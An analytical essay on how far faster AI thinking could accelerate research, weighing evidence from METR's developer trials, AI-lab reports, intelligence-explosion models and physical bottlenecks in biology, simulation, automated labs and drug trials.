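AI research ought to be the experimental science that fast minds can speed up most. Its experiments run on computers, so a machine can start one in seconds and read the result as a file, without waiting for cells to grow or deliveries to arrive. Progress in AI also makes the machine better at further research. For these reasons, many people who use the speed argument today apply it to AI research. But the experiments would still take as long to run, because a faster mind doesn't speed up the computers that run them.

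### What a training run looks like to a fast mind

A one-gigahertz processor would seem to run at one kilohertz to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human. That is a thousandth of the speed of a late-1970s home computer. Compiling a program (translating it into instructions the chip can follow) might take half a minute of real time, which the mind would experience as almost a year.

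| Job | Time on the clock | Subjective time at 30 times | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling a program | 30 seconds | 15 minutes | 8 hours | 347 days |
| A small experiment | 1 hour | 30 hours | 42 days | 114 years |
| An overnight batch | 10 hours | 12.5 days | 1.1 years | 1,140 years |
| A large training run | 3 months | 7.5 years | 250 years | 250,000 years |

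The three months in the last row come from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which notes that training runs can take longer.

A fast mind can run many programs at once, but that does little to shorten a training run. In training, each batch of text is used to measure the model's errors and adjust its weights before the next batch is processed, so each update depends on the one before. Extra chips shorten each update only up to a point, as with token generation. To a researcher thinking 30 times faster than a human, one of the four-hour training steps in Zhang and colleagues' work would seem to last five days.

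The number of chips is a separate limit. A laboratory with enough compute for 100 experiments a week can't run more, whether its researchers have 200 ideas or 200,000. If the researchers are AI systems, they also need chips to run on, and a chip running a researcher can't run an experiment at the same time.

### Trials with software developers

Much of AI research is programming, which is easier to test in a controlled trial than research as a whole. METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, each taking about two hours, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When the developers used AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

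The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output.

Those models are far behind today's, so the slowdown is out of date. The developers' misjudgment is still relevant because many claims about AI research rest on what researchers believe about their own speed. A 20% cut in time would have made the developers 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% longer, which made them 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

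METR began a second trial in August 2025. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. The larger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them held back some tasks because they might have to do them unaided, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. METR concluded that the trial probably understated the gain and began redesigning it.

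Both trials measured people using an AI tool. If a model writes an hour's worth of code in a minute, the person still has to read it at human speed. A fully automated researcher would remove this delay, so the trial results don't set an upper limit on what such a system could do.

### What the laboratories report

The companies' own figures show much larger changes. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, collect several of them. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding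 agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

These figures show that researchers use AI heavily, but they are weak evidence about the pace of research. By Amdahl's law, if 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI surely helps with the other 74% too, but the figure doesn't measure how much.

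A rise in code output is also hard to interpret. One commenter discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa considered researchers who spend half their time coding and must do a fixed amount of other work for every piece of code. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their code output. A larger rise would mean that AI is also speeding up the other work, or that people are writing less valuable code. Another comment described product teams that test more ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

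OpenAI describes moving from overnight batches of experiments to several rounds a day, which is closer to the kind of speedup the argument depends on. If three rounds fit into nine hours, each experiment needs less than three hours of chip time, so much of the old delay must have come from agents writing and analysing, or from people being asleep. Faster token output doesn't shorten the computation inside an experiment, so one that needs ten hours of computing still takes all night. OpenAI's account is good evidence that the gaps between experiments can shrink, but it gives no count of experiments before and after.

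Surveys of staff are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had relied on in a risk report, and objected to its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a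 speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

The public estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

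*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement) says the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the part most relevant to premise 5.

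Mowshowitz also points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with one release and no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend. The acceleration surprised some well-informed people, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic was less certain than its public statements suggested. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning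 threshold in July.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more:

1. A model's ability depends on its algorithms and on training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
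2. Better algorithms take both thinking and experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace rises with the square root of the amount of thinking, so researchers must get through 4 to 9 times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers may need to be about 10 times as fast.

Cotra compares the speedup from AI to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. If they overestimate as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true figure would be about 8, close to Cotra's 10.

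The second step assumes that thinking can partly replace experiments. If it couldn't, and thinking were half the work, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup in algorithmic progress to a factor of 2, so no amount of thinking could triple the pace. METR's result would be evidence against that limit if Anthropic's experiment compute had stayed the same, but it probably grew.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this objection. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

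software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Progress is four times as fast if labour and compute both quadruple, but only 2.1 times as fast if labour alone does. Allowing for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. This weakens the case for premise 5, since it suggests the company needed many more chips as well as faster thinking.

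### Whether thinking can replace experiment compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiment compute from what AI companies bought. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing per researcher. A company that needs them in fixed proportions won't change the mix. If companies keep their costs as low as they can, then:

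log(compute per researcher) = constant + elasticity × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

If computing halved in price relative to wages, companies would use six times as much of it per researcher with an elasticity of 2.58, and the same amount as before with an elasticity of zero.

The data are 27 observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu analysed them in two ways. One analysis uses the raw amount of computing. The other uses the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model, because results from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one.

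| | Counting raw computing | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price compared with wages | Fell sharply | Rose |
| Share of research spending | Rose | Rose |
| Interpretation | Companies replaced people with cheap computing | Companies paid more because they could not do without experiments |
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |

The two answers are opposite because the largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so an experiment near the frontier became more expensive even though each operation cost less every year. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, which looks like substitution if computing is considered to have become cheaper and like necessity if it is considered to have become more expensive.

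An elasticity below zero is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the earlier section's production function, an elasticity of zero means that extra thinking adds nothing unless experiments also grow, while 2.58 means that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. The first has better data behind it, but adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if the estimate described research correctly. For the second, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company spent a third as much on research computing as on training every year. The only figure for how companies divide their computing was a press report that OpenAI did so in 2024. The assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at a constant, and they warn that the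 second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

If the elasticity is below one, faster thinking alone could sustain an intelligence explosion on existing hardware only if good ideas kept getting easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because if ideas did keep getting easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

### Getting more out of each experiment

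People who expect experiment compute to be a minor obstacle usually reply that researchers can learn more from the same chips. The most powerful way to do this is to run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and faster thinking might let them use even smaller ones. But some advances are hard to see at small scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when models are trained with a lot of compute but fairly small gains when they are trained with little.

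Researchers could also choose better experiments. If one idea in ten works, an AI that picks ideas that work half the time would get five times as many successes from the same number of tests. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict better than experts which ideas will succeed. The most this could increase successes in this example is tenfold, because even perfect judgment can't yield more than one success per test.

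Fewer bugs would help a little. If mistakes in the code ruin a third of runs, preventing them yields 50% more useful runs. The evidence that AI can do this is mixed so far, because GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

If experiments were a tenth of the size, researchers were five times better at choosing them, and 1.5 times as many runs worked, the same compute would produce 75 times as many useful results. These numbers are illustrative, but such gains could let thinking replace a large amount of experiment compute. The gains would be hard to repeat, because once nearly every run works and nearly every idea succeeds, further progress needs more chips or still smaller experiments.

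Developers can improve an existing model without a large training run by training it further, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. These gains matter most for the limit set by training time, because a three-month run takes three months even if researchers choose it well. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how large these gains can be.

More efficient algorithms may not overcome a shortage of chips for experiments. They let a laboratory run an old experiment with fewer chips, but they also let it train a more capable model on the chips it has. If experiments have to grow with the largest models to remain useful, the laboratory can run no more useful experiments than before.

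### Two models of AI improving itself

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do all AI research, OpenAI could have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times too high or too low. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI could generate a day by the roughly 500,000 that corresponded to a researcher's eight-hour day in METR's RE-Bench. Nearly all of this labor would come from copies working in parallel. At 103 tokens a second, the measured speed of Claude Fable 5.2, one copy would do the researcher's eight-hour day of work in 81 minutes, only about six times faster than the person.

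Their model of the feedback loop is:

rate of improvement = (software quality)^(1 − β) × (research labour)^λ

λ is how much additional researchers contribute, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation, research labour grows in proportion to software quality, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. Progress then accelerates if λ ÷ β is greater than 1.

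Chan and colleagues use averages from three areas of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

By the ninth doubling, however, a doubling takes only 15 days. A three-month training run would not fit in that time, so the later doublings would have to come almost entirely from improvements that don't need one. The formula also leaves out limits on data and on compute for experiments. Ord's point about generation time applies here too, since progress can't accelerate indefinitely unless each round of research keeps getting shorter.

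The value of λ is also surprisingly high, since growth models usually keep it at or below 1 to allow for duplicated work. If λ were 1 and the ratio λ ÷ β stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would not accelerate. The data do not rule this out, because the uncertainty range for λ ÷ β extends below 1 in two of the three areas.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress and does not assume full automation. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. The paper separates them because the usual models treat a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible, since it implies that enough first-year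 computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

An explosion needs gains in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the pace. If AI did 90% of the tasks with unlimited efficiency, research capacity could rise at most tenfold when no task can substitute for another, or 366-fold at the substitutability Tadepalli considers most likely. Gains in capability alone would let AI do more tasks, but the same chips would have to cover them all with no increase in the total supply of machine thinking.

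Tadepalli then compares the growth of each with the growth of research effort, and an explosion requires both ratios to be above 1:

- **Efficiency.** AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. Comparing the logarithms of the two gives a ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.
- **Capability.** METR's tasks serve as a guide to how research time is spread over tasks of different lengths. On that basis, each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The ratio is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

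An explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain numbers. Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, so the result depended mostly on how much research a chip can support, and existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. The paper deliberately leaves out experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu's question remains open, and a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even where both ratios are above 1.

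### Forecasts that depend on research speed

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has unusually explicit assumptions about speed. In March 2027 its fictional company runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times faster than a person, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as before. By September it has 300,000 copies of a better model thinking 50 times faster than people, and progress is 50 times as fast. The scenario attributes this modest gain to a shortage of computing power for experiments.

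Those 300,000 copies do as much thinking as 15 million people. If the company started with 1,000 researchers, a 15,000-fold increase in thinking has made progress 50 times as fast. In the earlier production function, with equal weight on thinking and experiments, that corresponds to an *r* between −0.1 and 0. The scenario includes a serious bottleneck, but a much weaker one than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies. Mowshowitz judges that METR's estimate of a twofold speedup puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario.

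Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Besides METR's report, his main reason was how quickly AI had learned to solve open problems in mathematics. AI research may suit AI systems even better than mathematics does, because companies want methods that work and don't much mind whether anyone understands why.

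Patel also argues that many advances in AI come from combining existing ideas, which machines do well. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that someone could have invented the transformer two years before it was published in 2017. If so, a lack of thinking delayed it more than a lack of experiments, though inventions often look easier in hindsight.

The comparison with mathematics is stronger evidence about how good AI could become at AI research than about how fast that research would go. A computer can check a proof without training a model, but showing that a new training method works takes at least one training run. AI could become the best researcher in the field and still spend much of its time waiting for results.

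Cotra draws an even shorter forecast from METR's report. If the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Experiments would have to keep up with thinking at every stage, and Tadepalli's objection applies each time. A company can buy more chips after the first speedup, but it can't multiply its chip supply every few months.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil expected a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gave about a 20% chance there that an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil has long argued that research needs computing power and data as well as thinking, so a surge in thinking alone would soon add little progress. A 2024 estimate that Erdil worked on, based on computer chess, put λ ÷ β at 0.83, too low for progress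 to accelerate, though its uncertainty range reached 1.12.

Even so, Erdil's timeline has shortened. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades, until around 2055. Erdil's median forecast is now about fifteen years earlier, if full automation and general intelligence mean roughly the same thing.

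## Laboratory experiments and data from the outside world

In most of the sciences that a fast mind might transform, experiments take place in cells, animals, furnaces or patients, and faster thinking does not speed these up. A biologist measuring how long mice live cannot buy a way to shorten the wait, whereas an AI company can buy more chips to run more experiments.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on the blog The Technium, Kelly imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears in February 2045 and argues that "not much" would happen the next day. Reading everything published about cells would not reveal how they age, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and collecting them takes experiments lasting days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would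 learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly is convincing about how long experiments take. The claim that existing data on ageing and nuclear fusion are insufficient is harder to judge, because Kelly doesn't show how anyone could tell whether they are.

### Waiting for cells, animals and patients

The table gives typical waits and how long each would seem to a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human.

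| What the researcher waits for | Time on the clock | Subjective time at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Human cells in a dish divide once | about 1 day | 2.7 years |
| Mice live out their natural lives | 2 to 3 years | 2,000 to 3,000 years |
| Patients take a lung drug for a full trial | 52 weeks | 1,000 years |
| Doctors follow patients for a decade | 10 years | 10,000 years |

Researchers can sometimes save time by studying an animal with a shorter lifespan. Some laboratory worms live for only about three weeks, but they are a poorer guide to people than mice are.

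Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts these limits but still expects very rapid progress. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists what holds intelligence back: the slowness of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around most of these over time, for example by developing cell tests that replace animal experiments.

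Amodei predicts that powerful AI would produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. That would be only about ten times the previous rate, even though the forecast assumes millions of copies of the AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei bases the factor of ten on an estimate that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few people make most of these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Amodei's main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a tool for editing genes.

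That example is weaker than it looks. In the 1980s, researchers saw an unexplained pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. They recognized it as a defence system only in the 2000s, when they found that the DNA between the repeats matched that of viruses. They had little to match it with until laboratories had sequenced enough viruses, so part of the delay came from missing data.

Amodei doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, but is open to the idea of 1,000 years in five to ten. These views are consistent, because some experiments have to follow others:

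shortest possible time = number of rounds that must happen in order × time per round

If a treatment takes eight successive rounds of mouse experiments and each lasts three months, developing it takes at least two years. More minds and laboratories could develop a hundred such treatments in that time, but they couldn't develop any of them in less than two years.

### Ways to need fewer experiments

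Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the objection in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to their book. They agree that a civilization thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. But they argue that it could avoid much of the waiting:

- It could think harder about old data and find that they already contain the answer.
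- It could look for a quicker test that is just as reliable.
- It could run many quick, unreliable tests at once and combine the results.
- It could test many things in one complicated experiment and untangle the results afterwards.
- It could build faster instruments, such as a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, so that the AI doesn't have to wait for laboratory staff.
- It could take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is right.

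Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes to argue that people already substitute thinking for testing when testing is hard. Programmers can test a change in minutes, so they try things and fix what breaks. Engineers can't repair a probe after launch, so they plan for years and equip it with general-purpose instruments for experiments they haven't thought of yet. The comparison is fair, but engineers can test a probe's parts on the ground, and they understand its physics much better than anyone understands a human cell.

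The third suggestion, combining unreliable tests, works best when the tests go wrong independently. Suppose a quick test gives the right answer 75% of the time. If a researcher runs 21 such independent tests at once, the majority answer will be right more than 99% of the time. But if a drug works in mice and not in people, 21 groups of mice will all give the same wrong answer.

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares use living cells as proof that very small machines can be fast. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second, and algae can double their numbers in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that testing would probably not slow a superintelligence much. Tiny instruments might well measure a diseased lung more quickly and in more detail, but they would not make the disease progress faster. To find out in less than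 a year whether a drug still works after a year, a researcher would need some early sign that reliably predicts the result.

### Relativity and the human genome

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the power of thought with Einstein's general theory of relativity. By their count, eight years passed before astronomers tested it on new data, by measuring how far the Sun bends starlight during the eclipse of May 1919. They argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for this test, because the theory already explained a known oddity in the orbit of Mercury.

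Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. The eight-year figure fits his earlier prediction of 1911, which gave only half the correct amount of bending. Astronomers tried to measure the bending in 1912 and 1914, but rain and then the First World War stopped them. If they had succeeded, they would have found the prediction wrong. Einstein corrected it by thinking, before anyone had measured the effect. This history supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better than their own version does.

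Einstein had very good data to think about. Mercury's orbit drifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. His 1913 draft of general relativity explained less than half of this extra drift, and the final version explained all of it. Astronomers knew about the extra drift only because they had tracked the planet precisely for generations.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest quicker tests that a fast civilization might have used, such as observing black holes or putting clocks on satellites. They grant that the clock test takes less than a day only for a civilization that already has space flight. Developing space flight to avoid the three-and-a-half-year wait would save time only if the development took less than three and a half years.

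Their example of preparing for several outcomes is the Global Positioning System. They write that its satellites had one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't, which is slightly inaccurate. In 1977, engineers launched a test satellite with a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. They left the correction off for about 20 days, found that the clock's drift was within 1% of the prediction, and then switched the correction on. This worked well because there were only two outcomes and a switch could handle both. Preparing for ten theories of Alzheimer's disease might mean giving a patient ten drugs at once, with all their side effects.

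Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and they say that researchers used better methods and equipment to map most of the genome in the last two years. But the main burst of sequencing came in 1999 and 2000, and filling gaps took another three years. About 8% of the genome remained unsequenced until 2022.

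The Human Genome Project finished in 13 years instead of 15, a gain of 15%, which is poor evidence for a large speedup. Later progress in sequencing is better evidence. A laboratory can now sequence a person's genome in about a day, thousands of times faster than the project did, because engineers kept improving the machines. One of the methods, shotgun sequencing, also shows how a complicated experiment can be untangled. It breaks DNA into millions of random pieces, reads them all, and uses a computer to work out how they fit together. The improvements to the machines took people two decades. A fast mind could have designed the machines sooner, but it would still have had to build and test each generation.

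### How much a few observations can reveal

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* makes a bold claim about how little data a good mind needs. On an Earth where people as clever as Einstein are common, the stars begin to flicker in code, at one bit a second. After about seven weeks, astronomers have a picture of 4.2 million bits. People have a decade to study each picture before the next arrives. They work out most of the physics of the senders' universe from the first three, and by the fifth almost nothing surprises them.

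Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would have come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

Information theory does set a limit, as the story acknowledges. One bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, so:

fewest yes-or-no observations = log₂(number of equally likely possibilities)

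Twenty perfect yes-or-no observations are enough to pick one explanation out of a million. If each takes a week and the researcher needs its result to choose the next, they take 20 weeks. If the researcher can plan all twenty in advance and run them together, they take one week. A test that is right only 75% of the time supplies about 0.19 bits of information instead of one bit, so at least 106 such tests would be needed.

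These are minimums, and reaching them requires observations that split the possibilities evenly. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that a webcam can't supply such observations. Two apples hanging half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes them several billion times harder. On camera, apples falling side by side appear to stay the same distance apart, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To measure the attraction, the physicist Henry Cavendish needed an experiment built for the purpose, with a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance in a sealed enclosure.

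titotal also showed readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and asked them to consider how a superintelligence might derive general relativity from the two. Both pictures turned out to be computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be among the hypotheses, and titotal accepts that an AI could find the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experiments. The speed argument depends on how much of an answer the existing data contain. The basic laws of physics fit on a page, so a few precise measurements can distinguish between candidate laws. A cell is the product of billions of years of accidents, and no short formula predicts which of its roughly 20,000 genes cause a disease. Biology therefore needs far more data, including data that nobody has collected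 yet.

### Simulating instead of measuring

Physicists know the equations that govern ordinary matter, so in principle a fast mind could calculate the result of an experiment instead of performing it. But the calculation would be very large, because an exact description has to cover every possible arrangement of all the electrons. If a computer divides space into ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons, which gives 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

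Physicists therefore use approximations. One common quick method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of electrons, and a more accurate one takes time proportional to the fourth power. If the quick method needs a minute for 100 electrons on a small supercomputer and the accurate one needs 100 minutes, larger samples take this long:

| Electrons | Quick method | More accurate method |
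|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

The quick method can be wrong by a factor of two about a material's band gap, the range of energies its electrons can't have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED, for example. The accurate method is still wrong by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide, both far simpler than living tissue.

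A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would wait almost two subjective years for the 17-hour calculation. It could use that time to look for a better approximation, and it might find one, since today's approximations also came from thinking. But it would have to compare the new one's results with measurements to learn how far to trust it. It would also need to know the details of what it was simulating, such as a crystal's impurities or a patient's other illnesses.

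Kelly makes a similar point about simulated cells. Researchers have to check the simulation against real cells, which still work at their normal speed. But much of that delay occurs only once, because researchers can use a simulation thousands of times after it has proved reliable for a certain kind of question.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example so far of a computer replacing laboratory experiments. It predicts in minutes what often took a laboratory months to measure. But its developers trained it on more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about 50 years, so it still depended on earlier experiments. Data on what drugs do inside people are much scarcer. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2025) warns that researchers have tested many AI methods mainly on computers, and that the results often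 fail to carry over to the laboratory or to living things.

### Laboratories run by AI

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of how much AI and robots have sped up particular tasks.

| Task | Before | After | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an encyclopedia-style article on a scientific topic | 10–40 hours | 8 minutes | 75–300 |
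| A research project done entirely on computers | 7–14 weeks | 8 hours | 150–300 |
| 688 chemistry experiments | 344 days | 8 days | about 40 |
| Heating a powder to form a new material | 2–6 hours | 10 minutes | 12–36 |
| Making a set of 20 compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 |
| A protein-engineering project | 6–12 months | 6 months | 1–2 |

The speedup for the computer-only project is calculated from all the hours in the researchers' 7 to 14 weeks, including nights and weekends. If they worked 40 hours a week, the machine was 35 to 70 times faster.

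The chemistry robot handled 16 samples in parallel. If all 16 places were full day and night, each experiment took about four and a half hours, roughly the half-day a person needs. The robot therefore did many more experiments, but a chemist who needed one result before planning the next would have waited about as long as before. Only the heating step itself became much faster, because engineers changed the process.

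The protein project is the most informative for the speed argument. It took six months, including time spent waiting for deliveries. The researchers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and that a laboratory working without interruption could finish in one or two weeks. Most of the six months was spent on neither thinking nor the biology itself, and a well-organized AI could probably save much of that time.

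Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated that the AI of 2025 could roughly double the speed of biomedical research, and that future systems might do mental tasks up to 100 times faster and physical ones up to 25 times faster. At those speeds, a year-long project split evenly between thinking and laboratory work would take about nine days. If the project included a three-month observation of mice, it would still take at least three months.

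The eight senior researchers who were consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and execution of experiments, and thought large gains in writing and publishing were more plausible. All eight expected the scientific community to adopt the new tools slowly. Eight people are a small sample, and the technology has improved a great deal since they judged it.

By mid-2026, at least one automated laboratory had far exceeded the estimate for physical work. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix, bake and scan new battery materials around the clock and an AI agent chooses what to try next. The lab completes rounds of experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops until someone fixes it. Early on, the staff also had to attach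 a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

Speed has also caused problems with quality. In 2023, the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later needed a correction. An AI as good as a human expert might have avoided these mistakes, but until one exists, people have to spend time checking the results.

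### One drug from start to finish

Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the most advanced drugs for which AI both chose the biological target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company developing it, reports that it now finds a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. That is 1.7 to 4 times as fast. The company still makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules for each project.

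The table combines the company's dates with those in Rentosertib Tracker's *A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*, an unofficial timeline.

| Stage | Time on the clock | Time each patient takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the molecule | 18 months | – |
| Start of Phase I (safety in healthy people) to start of Phase IIa | 20 months | – |
| Phase IIa (71 patients) | 11 months | 12 weeks |
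| End of Phase IIa to start of Phase III | 25 months | – |
| Phase III (320 patients), from July 2026 | at least 12 months | 52 weeks |

The stages add up to at least 86 months, of which the design work took 18. If a fast mind had done the design instantly, the whole process would still have taken 68 months and would have been only 1.26 times as fast.

But biology accounts for a small part of those 68 months. Patients in the two later trials take the drug for a total of 64 weeks, about 15 months. The remaining four years or so went to Phase I, finding patients, analysing results, dealing with regulators, preparing the next trial and probably raising money. A fast AI could do some of this work, and governments could speed up some of the rest. Even a perfectly run programme would need more than 15 months, but it could be about four times as fast as this one.

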